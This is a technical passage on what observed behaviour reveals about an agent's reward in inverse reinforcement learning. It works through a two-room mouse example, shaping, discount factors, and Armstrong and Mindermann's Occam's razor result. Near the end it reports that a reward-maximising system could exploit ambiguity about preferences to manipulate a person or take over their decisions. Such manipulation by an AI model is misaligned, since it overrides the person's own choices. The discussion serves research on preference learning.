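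Shaping may be hard to detect even while an agent is learning. The course notes *Reward Shaping* cite a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that a learner gets the same benefit if we leave the reward unchanged and add Φ to its initial value estimates. An agent that seems to like the pantry might therefore just have started with a high estimate of the pantry's value.

### Comparing loops

Shaping can change every individual reward, but without discounting it doesn't change the total reward around any closed loop. An agent that leaves state s and returns to it collects an extra Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, so it can't gain from shaping by going in circles. Similarly, a central force does no net work on a body that returns to its starting point.

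With discounting, a loop of T steps from s collects an extra (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s). This depends on the starting state and the length, but not on the route. Shaping therefore preserves the difference in total reward between two loops of equal length from the same state. From the pantry, for example, the mouse can spend two steps staying put or going to the nest and back:

| | Stay twice | Nest and back | Difference |
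|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1.9 | −1.9 | 3.8 |
| Second reward | 0 | −3.8 | 3.8 |

The observer can calculate the 3.8 without knowing either reward. The logarithm of the policy is one of the rewards that fit, so it must give the same difference. Staying twice gives −0.03 − 0.9 × 0.03, and going to the nest and back gives −3.39 − 0.9 × 0.53. The totals differ by about 3.8.

Jenner and colleagues state the rule for any two paths with the same start, end and length, of which loops are a special case. They also prove that a change that preserves all the differences between such paths must be shaping, as long as one state allows the agent to stay put and to reach every other state. The two-room environment meets this condition, and an observer who knows λ and γ can learn all of these differences from an entropy-regularised mouse there, but nothing more about the reward. Loops matter here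 for a different reason than in Bertrand's theorem, because the evidence is the difference in probability between two loops, one of which the mouse seldom takes.

### The same freedom in mechanics

Physicists have long known of a similar freedom in the Lagrangian, which for a body in a potential is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. The action is the integral of the Lagrangian over time. Among all the paths between two given points in a given time, the body follows one whose action stays the same, to first order, when the path changes slightly.

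A body moves exactly as before if we add dF/dt to its Lagrangian, where F is any function of position and time and dF/dt is its rate of change along the path. The action changes by F at the end minus F at the start, which is the same for every path being compared. Jenner and colleagues match the Lagrangian to the reward, the action to the discounted sum of rewards, and dF/dt to shaping. The term xv in the cart's cost is an example of dF/dt, with F = x²/2.

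Jenner and colleagues call the analogy far from perfect. Time in reinforcement learning usually comes in steps, and both environments and policies can be random, whereas classical mechanics is deterministic. Another difference matters more for inference. Adding dF/dt to the Lagrangian does not change the force, so the ambiguity affects an astronomer only if they want the Lagrangian itself. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward corresponds to the Lagrangian. The closest counterpart to the force is how much better one action is than another in the present state, which the policy of an entropy-regularised agent gives directly.

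### What different kinds of data leave open

Rewards can be inferred from other evidence besides choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward cannot be detected from each of several kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities. They let the reward depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action, which introduces a new ambiguity. If a door opens nine times in ten, a reward of −1 whether or not it opens has the same average as a reward of −2 when it opens and 8 when it jams, and the agent's choices depend only on the average. They call this kind of change redistribution.

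| What the observer has | Changes to the reward that leave no trace |
|---|---|
| The value of every action in every state | Redistribution |
| The policy of an entropy-regularised agent | Redistribution and shaping |
| Unlimited samples of that agent's behaviour | Redistribution, shaping and any change to transitions the agent can't reach |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
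| The exact total reward of every possible path from a starting state | Shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of paths | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons between pieces of paths | Changes to impossible transitions, rescaling and, in some environments, other changes that keep rewards in the same order |

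Noisy comparisons between two short pieces of behaviour reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones. A person who sometimes errs picks the better piece more reliably when the gap in reward is larger, so an observer can infer the size of the gap from the rate of mistakes. If the person never errs, the observer learns only how the pieces rank. The result depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on the observer seeing each comparison many times.

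Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues say that a use tolerates an ambiguity if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in that use. Finding an optimal policy for the same environment tolerates all the ambiguities in the table except the last, which can change which policy is optimal. For example, in a single choice between a certain reward of 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0, the gamble is better because it averages 5. Replacing the 10 with a 7 keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but the gamble then averages 3.5, so the certain 4 is better.

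### When the ambiguity is harmless

For many purposes, then, the observer doesn't need the agent's own reward. An engineer who wants a robot to match a human expert at a job in the same factory can use any reward in the set. In a new factory, a reward that differs from the true one only by shaping will work just as well, because shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment. Two agents whose rewards differ only in this way would behave identically in any environment as long as their discount factor stayed the same, so knowing which agent had which reward would probably not help an observer predict them.

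This defence is sound for true shaping, which attaches a reward to each move from one state to another. But an observer who sees the agent's policy in only one environment cannot tell whether the agent is rewarded for an action or for the move that the action usually causes. Suppose again that the door out of the nest starts to jam nine times in ten and, for simplicity, that the mouse is now perfectly optimal. With the first reward, pushing is worth about −0.5, so the mouse gives up.

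Suppose an observer has inferred the second reward and reads it as 8 for getting through the door. A failed push leaves the mouse in the nest, where shaping adds nothing, so its reward is still −1. The average reward for a push is 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. Since the pantry now has a value of 0, the value of pushing is −0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about −0.5 as before, so the prediction is correct.

If the observer instead reads the reward as 8 for each push, whether or not the door opens, pushing is worth about 64. The observer will then predict that the mouse keeps pushing and that, if it ever gets through, it will leave the food and go straight back to push again, because it loses only 11 on the return trip and can expect to gain more than that. Before the door jammed, every push had opened it, so both readings fitted the observations perfectly.

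Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can cause even larger errors. Wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can imply any average reward in the new one. Suppose the door had always jammed one time in ten. Rewards of −2 for getting through and 8 for a jam fit the same behaviour as 0 for getting through and −10 for a jam, since both average −1 per push. Once the door jams nine times in ten, the first pair averages 7 per push and the second −9. The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the outcome, but a reward for actions alone can also fail, as with the mouse that loves pushing.

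Even if the door works, changing the discount factor can make the two rewards produce different behaviour. With γ = 0.4, a mouse with the first reward stays in the nest, but under the second reward crossing is worth 8 and the mouse crosses. They differ because the shaping that connects the two rewards was correct only for γ = 0.9. An observer who could watch the mouse under both discount factors would see which prediction was right.

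## Observations that narrow the reward to one

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) confirms that, in one environment and with one discount factor, an entropy-regularised agent's policy determines its reward up to shaping. To identify the reward itself, the observer needs evidence that differs between rewards related by shaping. Observing the agent's policy under a second discount factor can provide it.

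### The same mouse under two discount factors

The mouse gets a reward of 0 for staying in the nest, 1 for staying in the pantry and −1 for crossing either way, with λ = 1. The observer doesn't know these rewards but sees how the mouse behaves with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4.

| Logarithm of the ratio of probabilities | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| In the nest, crossing to staying | 0.352 | −0.575 |
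| In the pantry, staying to crossing | 3.352 | 2.425 |
| Staying when in the pantry to staying when in the nest | 0.850 | 0.362 |

Let D₁ be how much more the pantry is worth than the nest when γ = 0.9, and D₂ the same gap when γ = 0.4. The top row shows how much the mouse prefers crossing to staying. That preference is the difference between the two rewards plus γ times the gap in value. The rewards are the same in both columns, so subtracting one column from the other leaves

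0.9D₁ − 0.4D₂ = 0.927.

A mouse that stays in a room gets a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability of staying plus (1 − γ) times the room's value. Staying in the pantry therefore pays 0.850 + 0.1D₁ more than staying in the nest according to one column, and 0.362 + 0.6D₂ more according to the other. Setting these equal gives

0.6D₂ − 0.1D₁ = 0.488.

The solution is D₁ = 1.50 and D₂ = 1.06. The reward for crossing from the nest is then 0.352 − 0.9 × 1.50 = −1 relative to staying there, and the reward for staying in the pantry is 0.850 + 0.1 × 1.50 = 1. The reward for crossing back is 2 lower than the reward for staying in the pantry, or −1. The observer has recovered all four rewards, apart from a constant added to each.

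The middle row of the table is a check. It gives 3.352 − 2.425 = 0.927, the same value as the top row. If the two values had differed, no single reward could have explained both policies.

### The general condition

Cao and colleagues prove the general result as their Theorem 2. Two agents share a reward but differ in their discount factors, their transition probabilities or both. Each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of an unknown value function, and equating the formulas gives one linear equation for each state and action:

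λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a)V₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a)V₂(s′).

With n states and k actions, that makes nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a)w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a)w₂(s′), for every s and a,

only when w₁ or w₂ is the same in every state. In that case the equations fix the values up to a constant, and the values fix the reward up to a constant. It is also possible that no reward fits both agents. For the two-room mouse, the condition amounts to replacing 0.927 and 0.488 with zeros, which forces both gaps to be zero, so the pair is value-distinguishing.

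Now suppose the mouse has to change rooms at every step and can only choose whether to walk or run. Adding 5 to both rewards in the nest never changes what the mouse does, because it will be in the nest on every other step whatever it chooses. This is true at any discount factor, so observing the mouse at a second one doesn't help.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. The matrix of coefficients in the linear system must have rank 2n − 1, one less than the maximum because a constant always stays hidden. If the two agents differ only in their discount factors, a simpler test subtracts each action's table of transition probabilities from the first action's table and stacks the results, which must have rank n − 1. The rank is 1, as required,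 for the mouse that can stay or cross. It is 0 for the mouse that can only walk or run to the other room, because the two tables are identical.

### Nearly identical agents

A pair can pass this test and still be useless in practice. Write a for the 0.927 and b for the 0.488. The solution for the mouse is

D₁ = [(1 − γ₂)a + γ₂b]/(γ₁ − γ₂).

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, an error of 0.01 in b changes D₁ by 0.008. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes D₁ by 0.89 and the inferred reward for crossing from the nest by 0.8, which could make a mouse that dislikes the walk appear almost indifferent to it.

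Cao and colleagues warn of this in general terms. The singular values of a linear system measure how strongly its output responds to changes in the unknowns in different directions. The smallest is always zero here, because a constant can always be added to the reward, so they recommend checking that the second smallest is not too small compared with the largest. Rolland and colleagues add that errors in the transition probabilities can make the rank test misleading. If every estimated transition table is within ε of the true one, in a suitable norm, the test is reliable when the second-smallest singular value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor.

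### Several environments

An experimenter can't set a mouse's discount factor but can make the door jam. Observing the mouse with a working door and with one that jams also satisfies the condition, provided the mouse's discount factor and its reward for each action stay the same. The equations for staying require the two value functions to agree, and the equation for pushing the door then determines the difference in value between the rooms.

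This argument assumes that a push earns the same reward whether or not the door opens. Otherwise, as in the previous section, the average reward for a push depends on how often the door opens, and the two observations no longer have the same reward R(s,a). Varying the discount factor avoids this problem but recovers only the average reward.

Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the mouse gets a bonus on sunny days. The mouse cannot affect the weather, so the bonus never affects its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified from any number of agents if part of the state changes independently of the actions and of the rest of the state. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm does not control the demand for its product.

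This may not matter for prediction. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two environments gives the right policy in a third if and only if seeing the agent in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. In one of their examples, wind pushes an agent around a grid. After the agent was observed under four wind distributions, further ones revealed nothing more about the reward. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it gave the right policy under new winds. They also prove that observing an agent at two discount factors is enough to predict its behaviour at any third if one action's transition table commutes with all the others. An action that leaves the agent where it is always meets this requirement.

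Another option is to allow fewer rewards. Rolland and colleagues consider a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799, and observing the firm at two levels of volatility gives only 552. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. With only three weights to find, the same observations identify the reward exactly, with no unknown additive constant, because no weighted sum of those three quantities is the same in every state.

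### When the observer designs the environment

Amin and Singh give the observer much more power by letting it choose any transition probabilities, including ones that let the agent jump between distant places. Their agent always takes the best action, and its reward depends only on the state.

The observer first looks for the best state. In each experiment, the observer pairs the states, and the agent can either stay where it is or jump to the partner state. Its choices eliminate half of the remaining candidates each time. The same procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying for ever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The observer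 can measure all the states at once, halving the range of possible α for each state with every experiment.

With 1,000 states, about 30 experiments are enough to determine every reward to within a thousandth of the scale. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The unit and the background level remain undetermined, as always with a perfect agent. The observer doesn't need to know the discount factor, because it affects both sides of each choice equally.

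Most experimenters can move the walls of a maze to test what a mouse finds rewarding. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always heads for a place x, and the observer wonders whether another place, y, is also rewarding. The observer can arrange the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent now goes to y and stays there, and its discount factor is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much as x.

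One strategy for choosing among a limited set of mazes is to always take the one guaranteed to rule out the most rewards. This works well because a maze never rules out more rewards later than it would have earlier. If some strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with n mazes, this one comes within ε of that reduction using n times a logarithmic factor as many. Calculating the best next maze exactly is usually too hard, but sampling can approximate it.

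### An agent with a deadline

As a deadline approaches, an agent has less future to consider, and its behaviour changes. Observing this change can replace observing the agent under a second discount factor. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case for deterministic environments where the reward for an action doesn't change over time and there is no extra reward at the end.

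With λ = 1 and no discounting, such an agent follows each path with probability proportional to e raised to the path's total reward. An observer can therefore calculate the difference between two paths' total rewards from how often the agent takes each path from the same start. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means the observer can also work out the reward for each action, up to a constant shared by all of them. That requires enough different paths to solve for the individual rewards.

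Observing the mouse that must change rooms at every step doesn't narrow the reward to one. All paths of the same length from the nest include the same number of decisions in each room. Adding 5 to both rewards in the nest therefore raises the total for each of these paths by the same amount, without changing the probabilities. The observer learns how much the mouse prefers walking to running in each room, but not how the rewards in the two rooms compare.

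Now the mouse can also stay in the nest, but it can no longer run, which keeps the list short. The reward is 0 for staying, −1 for walking out and 2 for walking back. The mouse has two steps.

| Path | Total reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 0 | 24% |
| Stay, walk out | −1 | 9% |
| Walk out, walk back | 1 | 67% |

The mouse stays and then walks out about 0.37 times as often as it stays twice. The logarithm of 0.37 is about −1, so the reward for walking out is 1 lower than for staying. The mouse goes out and back about 2.7 times as often as it stays twice, so the total reward for that trip is 1 higher than for staying twice. The reward for walking back must therefore be 2 higher than for staying, so this one extra option lets us compare rewards between the rooms.

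Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse likes from how it runs through a maze should use a maze with somewhere the mouse can stay still.

### Loops with a common factor

In the alternating environment, every loop has an even length. More generally, if the lengths of all loops share a factor p greater than 1, the states divide into p groups that the agent must visit in rotation. The time step then determines which group the agent is in, so a bonus for one group arrives on the same steps whatever the agent does.

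If the agent can stay put, it has a loop of length 1, so the loop lengths have no common factor greater than 1. Other loop lengths can also meet this condition. Cao and colleagues give an example with three rooms, in which an agent can go from A to B or C, but must go from C to B and from B to A. The loops A–B–A and A–C–B–A have lengths 2 and 3. In six steps, the agent can complete the short loop three times, visiting B three times, or the long loop twice, visiting B twice. A bonus for being in B therefore makes repeating the short loop more attractive relative to repeating the long one.

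Kim and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, the reward is strongly identifiable, given a late enough deadline, exactly when the loop lengths have no common factor above 1. The proof uses the fact that if two whole numbers are coprime, meaning that they share no factor above 1, we can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding copies of them. The agent can therefore use up spare time by going round loops and reach any state at one chosen late moment.

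Cao and colleagues extend this to random environments and to problems with a known final reward. They work backwards from the last step, where only the immediate and final rewards matter, so the policy determines the reward for each action up to one unknown number per state. Earlier choices depend on the numbers for the states the agent may reach next. Those numbers can be found if different sequences of actions lead the agent to divide its time among the states in enough independent ways (Theorem 4). The agent must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps (Theorem 3).

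Their Corollary 1 gives deadlines that are long enough for a deterministic environment where every state is within d steps of the start. If the agent can stay put at the start, d + 1 steps are enough, which is why two were enough for the mouse. If loops of coprime lengths R and R′ pass through the start, d + RR′ steps are enough, or 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 for the three rooms. The same bounds hold in a random environment if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible successors. Without such control the result can fail. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, the agent moves to a random state whatever it does, so its behaviour can't reveal that it likes one state more than the rest.

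The final reward has to be known because shaping would otherwise be undetectable. Without discounting, shaping changes the total reward by Φ at the last state minus Φ at the first. With a deadline, this normally affects behavior because the agent can try to finish where Φ is high, but an unknown final reward could cancel the effect exactly. A reward that can vary freely from step to step is also unidentifiable.

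In Bertrand's theorem, learning that every orbit closes rules out nearly all forces, whereas the alternating mouse's regular returns to the nest rule out no rewards. The mouse has no alternative, so it would return just as regularly under any reward and never makes a choice that would show what it wants.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the observer assumes that the reward depends on the state and not on the action, one environment and one discount factor can be enough. The immediate reward is then the same for every action, so any preference between two actions must come from where they lead:

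λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)]V(s′).

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 0 for each step in the nest and 1 for each step in the pantry, whatever it does there. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, it chooses the pantry for its next step 71 per cent of the time, from either room. The logarithm of 0.71/0.29 is about 0.9, and dividing by γ gives a difference of 1 between the values of the two rooms. Since the mouse behaves the same way in both rooms, this difference comes entirely from the immediate reward, so the observer has recovered the reward up to a constant.

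Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. In a deterministic environment, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. For example, suppose an agent must move to a neighbouring room at each step around a ring of rooms. If there are five rooms, all of them are linked, but if there are four, the agent alternates between odd and even rooms, so a bonus for the odd ones can't be detected. Rolland and colleagues note that, for any environment, a state-only reward is identifiable from one agent under the same condition that makes an unrestricted reward identifiable from behaviour under two discount factors.

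The observer can partly test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. The original mouse, which dislikes crossing, gives a gap of 0.352/0.9 = 0.39 in the nest and 3.352/0.9 = 3.72 in the pantry, and no state-only reward fits both. But passing the test doesn't establish the assumption. If a state-only reward explains a policy, so do rewards that depend on the action, such as the logarithm of the policy.

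### Fixing the reward for one action

Economists often fix the reward for one action in every state, and Kang attributes this "anchor-action" assumption to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. If a₀ is the anchor, the reward formula rearranges to

V(s) = R(s,a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a₀)V(s′).

The observer knows everything in this equation except V. Since γ is less than 1, the equation has exactly one solution for V, which then gives the reward for every other action.

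Setting one option's reward to zero is only a convention in a single choice, where only the differences between rewards matter, but in a sequence of choices it assumes that the option gives the same reward in every state. If the observer of the original mouse sets the reward for staying to zero in both rooms, the calculation gives 8 for crossing to the pantry and −11 for crossing back. This is the second of the three rewards in the previous section, and it gives the wrong prediction when the discount factor falls to 0.4.

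Suppose instead that the observer has measured the passage and knows that crossing has a reward of −1 in both directions. The same calculation, with this fact about the mouse's world as its anchor, returns the true reward.

John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus depot replaced its engines suggests an anchor of this kind. A new engine probably costs the same whatever the mileage of the old one, and a price list could confirm this. A comparable fact is much harder to find for a person choosing between working and staying at home, since time at home may be worth more to someone who is ill or has a young child. An anchor set to zero for convenience should count as an assumption about preferences, and any prediction that depends on it should come with that warning.

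### How quickly more data helps

Everything so far has assumed that the observer knows the policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study how fast an estimate of the reward improves as demonstrations accumulate. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent acts for a fixed number of steps. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrations. In deterministic environments where the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The result covers continuous states and actions.

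Their error measure does not count any change to the weights that leaves behaviour exactly as it was. Their main theorem assumes that no such changes exist, so the weights are identifiable from the start. If no reward in the class fits the agent, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights at the same rate.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* drops the assumption of known features and allows states to vary continuously in d dimensions. If the agent's values for its actions are smooth to order β, the squared error in the estimated reward falls roughly as N^(−2β/(2β+d)), where N is the number of observed steps. For β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and 11 times as much in ten. This error is measured against the reward that the method's least-squares rule selects, which may not be the agent's.

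In a game with several players, if the other players' policies are known and fixed, they can be treated as part of one player's environment, and a single set of observations leaves one unknown number per state. New opponents change that environment, as Theorem 2 requires, but they also change the player's average reward when the reward depends on what the opponents do, as it often does. In that case, the theorem does not apply directly.

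### What the observer has to know already

All these proofs assume that the observer knows the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that their results also hold if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy, but the observer still has to know which function it is. The theorems about entropy-regularised agents also require the observer to know λ and the discount factors.

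The observed policies may not reveal a mistake about the discount factors. In the mouse example, suppose the true factors are 0.9 and 0.4, but the observer believes the lower one is 0.5. The equations become 0.9D₁ − 0.5D₂ = 0.927 and 0.5D₂ − 0.1D₁ = 0.488. With the reward for staying in the nest set to 0, solving them gives rewards of −1.24 for crossing from the nest, 1.03 for staying in the pantry and −0.73 for crossing back. The check between the two rooms still succeeds, because it doesn't involve the discount factors, and the inferred reward reproduces both policies exactly. The observer would conclude that the mouse finds the way out much harder than the way back.

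## When the link between reward and behaviour is unknown or wrong

An observer who is mistaken about a mouse's discount factor can infer the wrong reward from perfect data, with no sign of the mistake. If the observer doesn't know the rest of the behavioural model either, no amount of behaviour can rule out any reward.

Mechanics would have the same problem if we didn't know the law of motion. We use Newton's second law to work out the force on a planet from its acceleration. Suppose the law were different, and acceleration was the force divided by r³. A planet on an ellipse with the Sun at a focus would then need a force proportional to its distance from the Sun, since kr/r³ = k/r². If bodies instead accelerated in the opposite direction to the force, the Sun would have to repel the planets. It could even be that planets move in ellipses whatever the force on them, and that there is no force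 at all. All three accounts give the orbits that astronomers observe.

Physicists can reject these accounts because they can measure forces without looking at orbits. A spring balance measures how hard a spring pulls, and a trolley attached to the spring shows how much acceleration that pull produces. Physicists can then apply the law that passes such tests to the planets. Nobody has a comparable way to measure what a mouse or a person wants without looking at their behaviour.

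### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved the corresponding result for agents. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where p is a behavioural model and R is a reward. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so the observer could learn nothing more by watching for longer.

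Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a behavioural model p for which p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the model that produces π whatever the reward.

In the previous section, a second environment or discount factor could reveal the reward because the observer knew the behavioural model. Without that knowledge, the extra data doesn't help, because a model that ignores the reward can match the agent's behaviour in every environment.

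Take the mouse that always crosses from the nest and stays in the pantry. Each row of this table fits its behaviour.

| Behavioural model | Stay in nest | Cross to pantry | Stay in pantry | Cross to nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the best plan, with γ = 0.9 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Indifferent: crosses from the nest and stays in the pantry, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
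| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Makes the worst plan, with γ = 0.9 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. The indifferent mouse wants nothing and behaves as it does anyway. The greedy mouse wants to do whatever it does, so it never makes a mistake, while the anti-greedy mouse does the wrong thing at every step.

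The last row reverses both signs in the first row. This mouse hates being in the pantry but plans so badly that it always ends up there. Someone who wanted to help the mouse couldn't tell from its choices whether to keep the pantry full, which would help if the first row were right, or lock the door, which would help if the last row were.

Acting for an agent whose reward we don't know can therefore be costly. The regret of a policy is the difference between the total reward it collects and the most that any policy could collect:

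Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy π we choose,

max Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R) over all π′ and R.

The argument uses the reward with the largest possible gap, M, between the totals of its best and worst policies. If our policy's total is in the lower half of that gap, our regret is at least M/2. If it is in the upper half, reversing the sign of the reward swaps the best and worst policies, so our regret is again at least M/2. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, M is 20. Some reward therefore gives our policy a regret of at least 10, and by Theorem 1 the agent's behaviour can't exclude that reward.

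### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

The indifferent and anti-greedy mice look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, doesn't exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

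Adding a brief instruction to apply p to R turns the shortest program for any pair that fits the policy into a program for the policy itself. Another brief instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the instruction is to follow this policy and set all rewards to zero. For the greedy pair, it is to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, then choose the action with the highest reward. The program for each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Reversing both signs in a pair adds only two minus signs, so the program for the mouse that plans as badly as possible is about as long as the program for the mouse that plans well.

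Armstrong and Mindermann prove these statements for any programming language in which such instructions add no more than c bits to a program. They call the results semi-formal because it is a matter of judgement whether ordinary languages satisfy this for a small c. We could invent a language that represented our favourite pair by a single 0 and every other pair by an extremely long string.

A few extra bits can matter, though, because in the standard version of Occam's razor each one halves the probability of a hypothesis, so ten make it about a thousand times less likely. The theorems alone therefore don't show that a degenerate pair is as probable as the true one. Showing that also requires the pair people would consider reasonable to be well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and support this with qualitative arguments.

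One of these arguments is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planning would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in one study changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument. A description of someone's reward would therefore contain information about whoever was judging it, and the policy doesn't include that information. Finally, nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, although people have tried for a very long time.

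Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain among the simplest even if we also count the programs' running time. Some people have suggested requiring the model and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but an observer could still use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

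### What would rule out the unwanted pairs

Defenders of Occam's razor have a good reply to the conjecture. If people behave as they do because their brains hold something like goals and work out how to pursue them, the shortest program for a person's policy would contain the true pair. A degenerate pair contains the policy, so its program would consist of the true pair plus some extra code, making it longer than the true pair alone. They add that the original argument would also count against Occam's razor in physics, where it works well, because we could describe the universe with no laws of physics by putting everything that happens into its initial conditions.

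This reply depends on an empirical claim about how brains produce behaviour, which behaviour alone can't confirm. A sceptic may doubt that anyone has a single reward in their head, and suspect that the simplest way to predict people involves neither rewards nor planning. The reply is also weaker against the pair with both signs reversed, because a program that maximises a reward is about as long as one that minimises its negative, and both produce the same behaviour. The sign matters only when somebody uses the reward to decide what is good for the agent.

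For the same reason, the comparison with physics is limited. A physicist who reverses the sign of both the force and the law of motion still predicts the right orbits and loses nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we attribute beliefs and desires to things in order to predict them, but the essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* argues that we look for a person's preferences in order to satisfy them. An account of those preferences can predict the person's behaviour perfectly and still be useless for satisfying them.

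Looking inside the agent can provide evidence that its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting as if he had it. Alice may call because she wants Bob's money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

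If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. This would distinguish the two versions only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. In a brain, the variables have no labels, so the observer still needs a theory of what the internal states mean. We could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's hand, as we would with a friend, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many assumptions when we interpret such behaviour.

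Researchers can also try to learn people's biases from data. By Theorem 1, behaviour alone is not enough, so they have to add an assumption. They can study tasks where they already know the reward, learn how people fall short in them, and assume that people fall short in the same way elsewhere. Or they can start from a model of someone who is nearly rational and let it adapt to the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt along these lines promising. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps. They also describe a 2021 study in which Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models could produce large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduced these errors.

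Armstrong and Mindermann recommend stating the missing assumptions openly. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. For the mouse, assuming that it responds to rewards excludes the indifferent pair. Assuming that it doesn't seek out bad outcomes excludes the anti-greedy pair and the one with both signs reversed. The greedy pair remains until we also assume, say, that the mouse looks ahead. Anyone who rejects one of these assumptions can infer a different reward from the same behaviour, but the source of the disagreement is then clear.

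The choice of assumptions also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement leads someone to buy a product they would otherwise have ignored. We could say that they want the product and are acting rationally, or that their wants haven't changed and the advertisement has overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system trying to maximise a person's reward might exploit this ambiguity. If it gives even a small probability to the first account, it may expect to gain by making the person pursue a goal that is very easy to satisfy. If the person isn't fully rational to begin with, the system can certainly gain by taking over their decisions.

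### Which small errors are harmless

In practice, researchers choose a behavioural model and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that model are harmless, assuming unlimited data and no restriction on the reward. An error is harmless in the weaker sense if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and in the stronger sense if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

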